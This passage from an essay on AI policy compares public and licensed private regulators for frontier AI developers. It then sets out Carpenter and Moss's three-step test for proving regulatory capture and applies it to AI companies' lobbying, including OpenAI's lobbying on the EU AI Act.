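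| | Public regulator | Clark and Hadfield | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules | Government staff | Licensed private regulators, to meet government targets | Licensed private bodies |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | Yes, but they choose their regulator | No, but members get legal protection |
| Who disciplines the regulator | Legislators and courts | The government, by withdrawing licences | The government, by withdrawing licences |
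| Main capture risk | Staff rely on companies for knowledge and future jobs | Regulators go easy on clients to keep them | The same, and victims lose some of their right to sue |

The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's favourite model for AI regulation, is a public regulator, but it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House of Representatives investigation found that some of those employees had known of problems and not passed them on. A public AI regulator with too few experts would also be tempted to delegate work to the companies it regulates.

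Private regulators can pay higher salaries and change their methods faster than government agencies. But there are only about five frontier AI developers. If three regulators shared them, each would have one or two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income or all of it. A regulator in that position is unlikely to fail a client's model. The Gujarat experiment suggests the government could fix this by assigning regulators at random and paying them from a common fund. That would remove most of the competition Clark and Hadfield wanted but keep their idea of letting private experts meet public targets.

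Ball's proposal also gives companies a strong reason to choose the laxest body, because they would get protection from lawsuits even if its standards were lax. The government could withdraw that body's licence, but it would need its own experts to notice the problem. Under these proposals, the government would therefore still have to hire people who understand AI.

For frontier models, a public regulator with its own testers looks like the better choice, at least while there are so few companies to watch. Private regulators make more sense for the thousands of businesses that use AI in hospitals, banks and schools, because a regulator with that many clients would depend less on any one of them.

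### How to prove regulatory capture

People who study these institutions need a way to tell whether one has failed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They count a rule as captured only if industry, by its own intent and action, has repeatedly turned it away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter's chapter on measurement asks a researcher to do three things:

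1. State what the public interest required, in a form that other people could challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule at all, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good. In a third kind, "corrosive" capture, companies weaken or remove rules instead of using them to keep out competitors. Most of the lobbying by Meta, Google and OpenAI would count as corrosive capture if anyone could prove it was capture.

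A rule's effect on competition isn't enough to show that companies influenced it. In Carpenter's 2004 model of drug approval, a regulator that cares only about patients and its own reputation still approves drugs from older, larger companies faster, because it knows more about them. An AI agency might similarly trust OpenAI sooner than a startup, even if nobody had lobbied it.

OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels shows how much evidence the test requires. *TIME* reported in 2023 that several changes OpenAI had asked for later appeared in the European Parliament's version of the AI Act. That partly satisfies the second and third steps. But Google and Microsoft wanted similar changes, so OpenAI may not have caused them. A reasonable person could also think that treating GPT-3 as high-risk would have been a mistake. The leaked Anthropic bill fails the test because it hasn't changed any law.

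Researchers could settle more of these cases if they collected records before the argument started. They would need every dated draft of a bill, with a note of who proposed each change, and the calendars of the officials who worked on it. They would also need independent estimates of the danger and of the rule's cost, made before anybody knew which version would pass. After the law took effect, they could track compliance costs, new entrants, market shares and the accidents it was supposed to prevent.

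Intent is the hardest thing to document, because the best evidence is in companies' internal messages. Historians learned what tobacco companies believed about smoking mostly because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of documents. The FTC investigation and California's lawsuit could uncover similar evidence about AI companies. A legislature could also require companies to keep their lobbying records for ten years, so the evidence still exists if a court asks for it.
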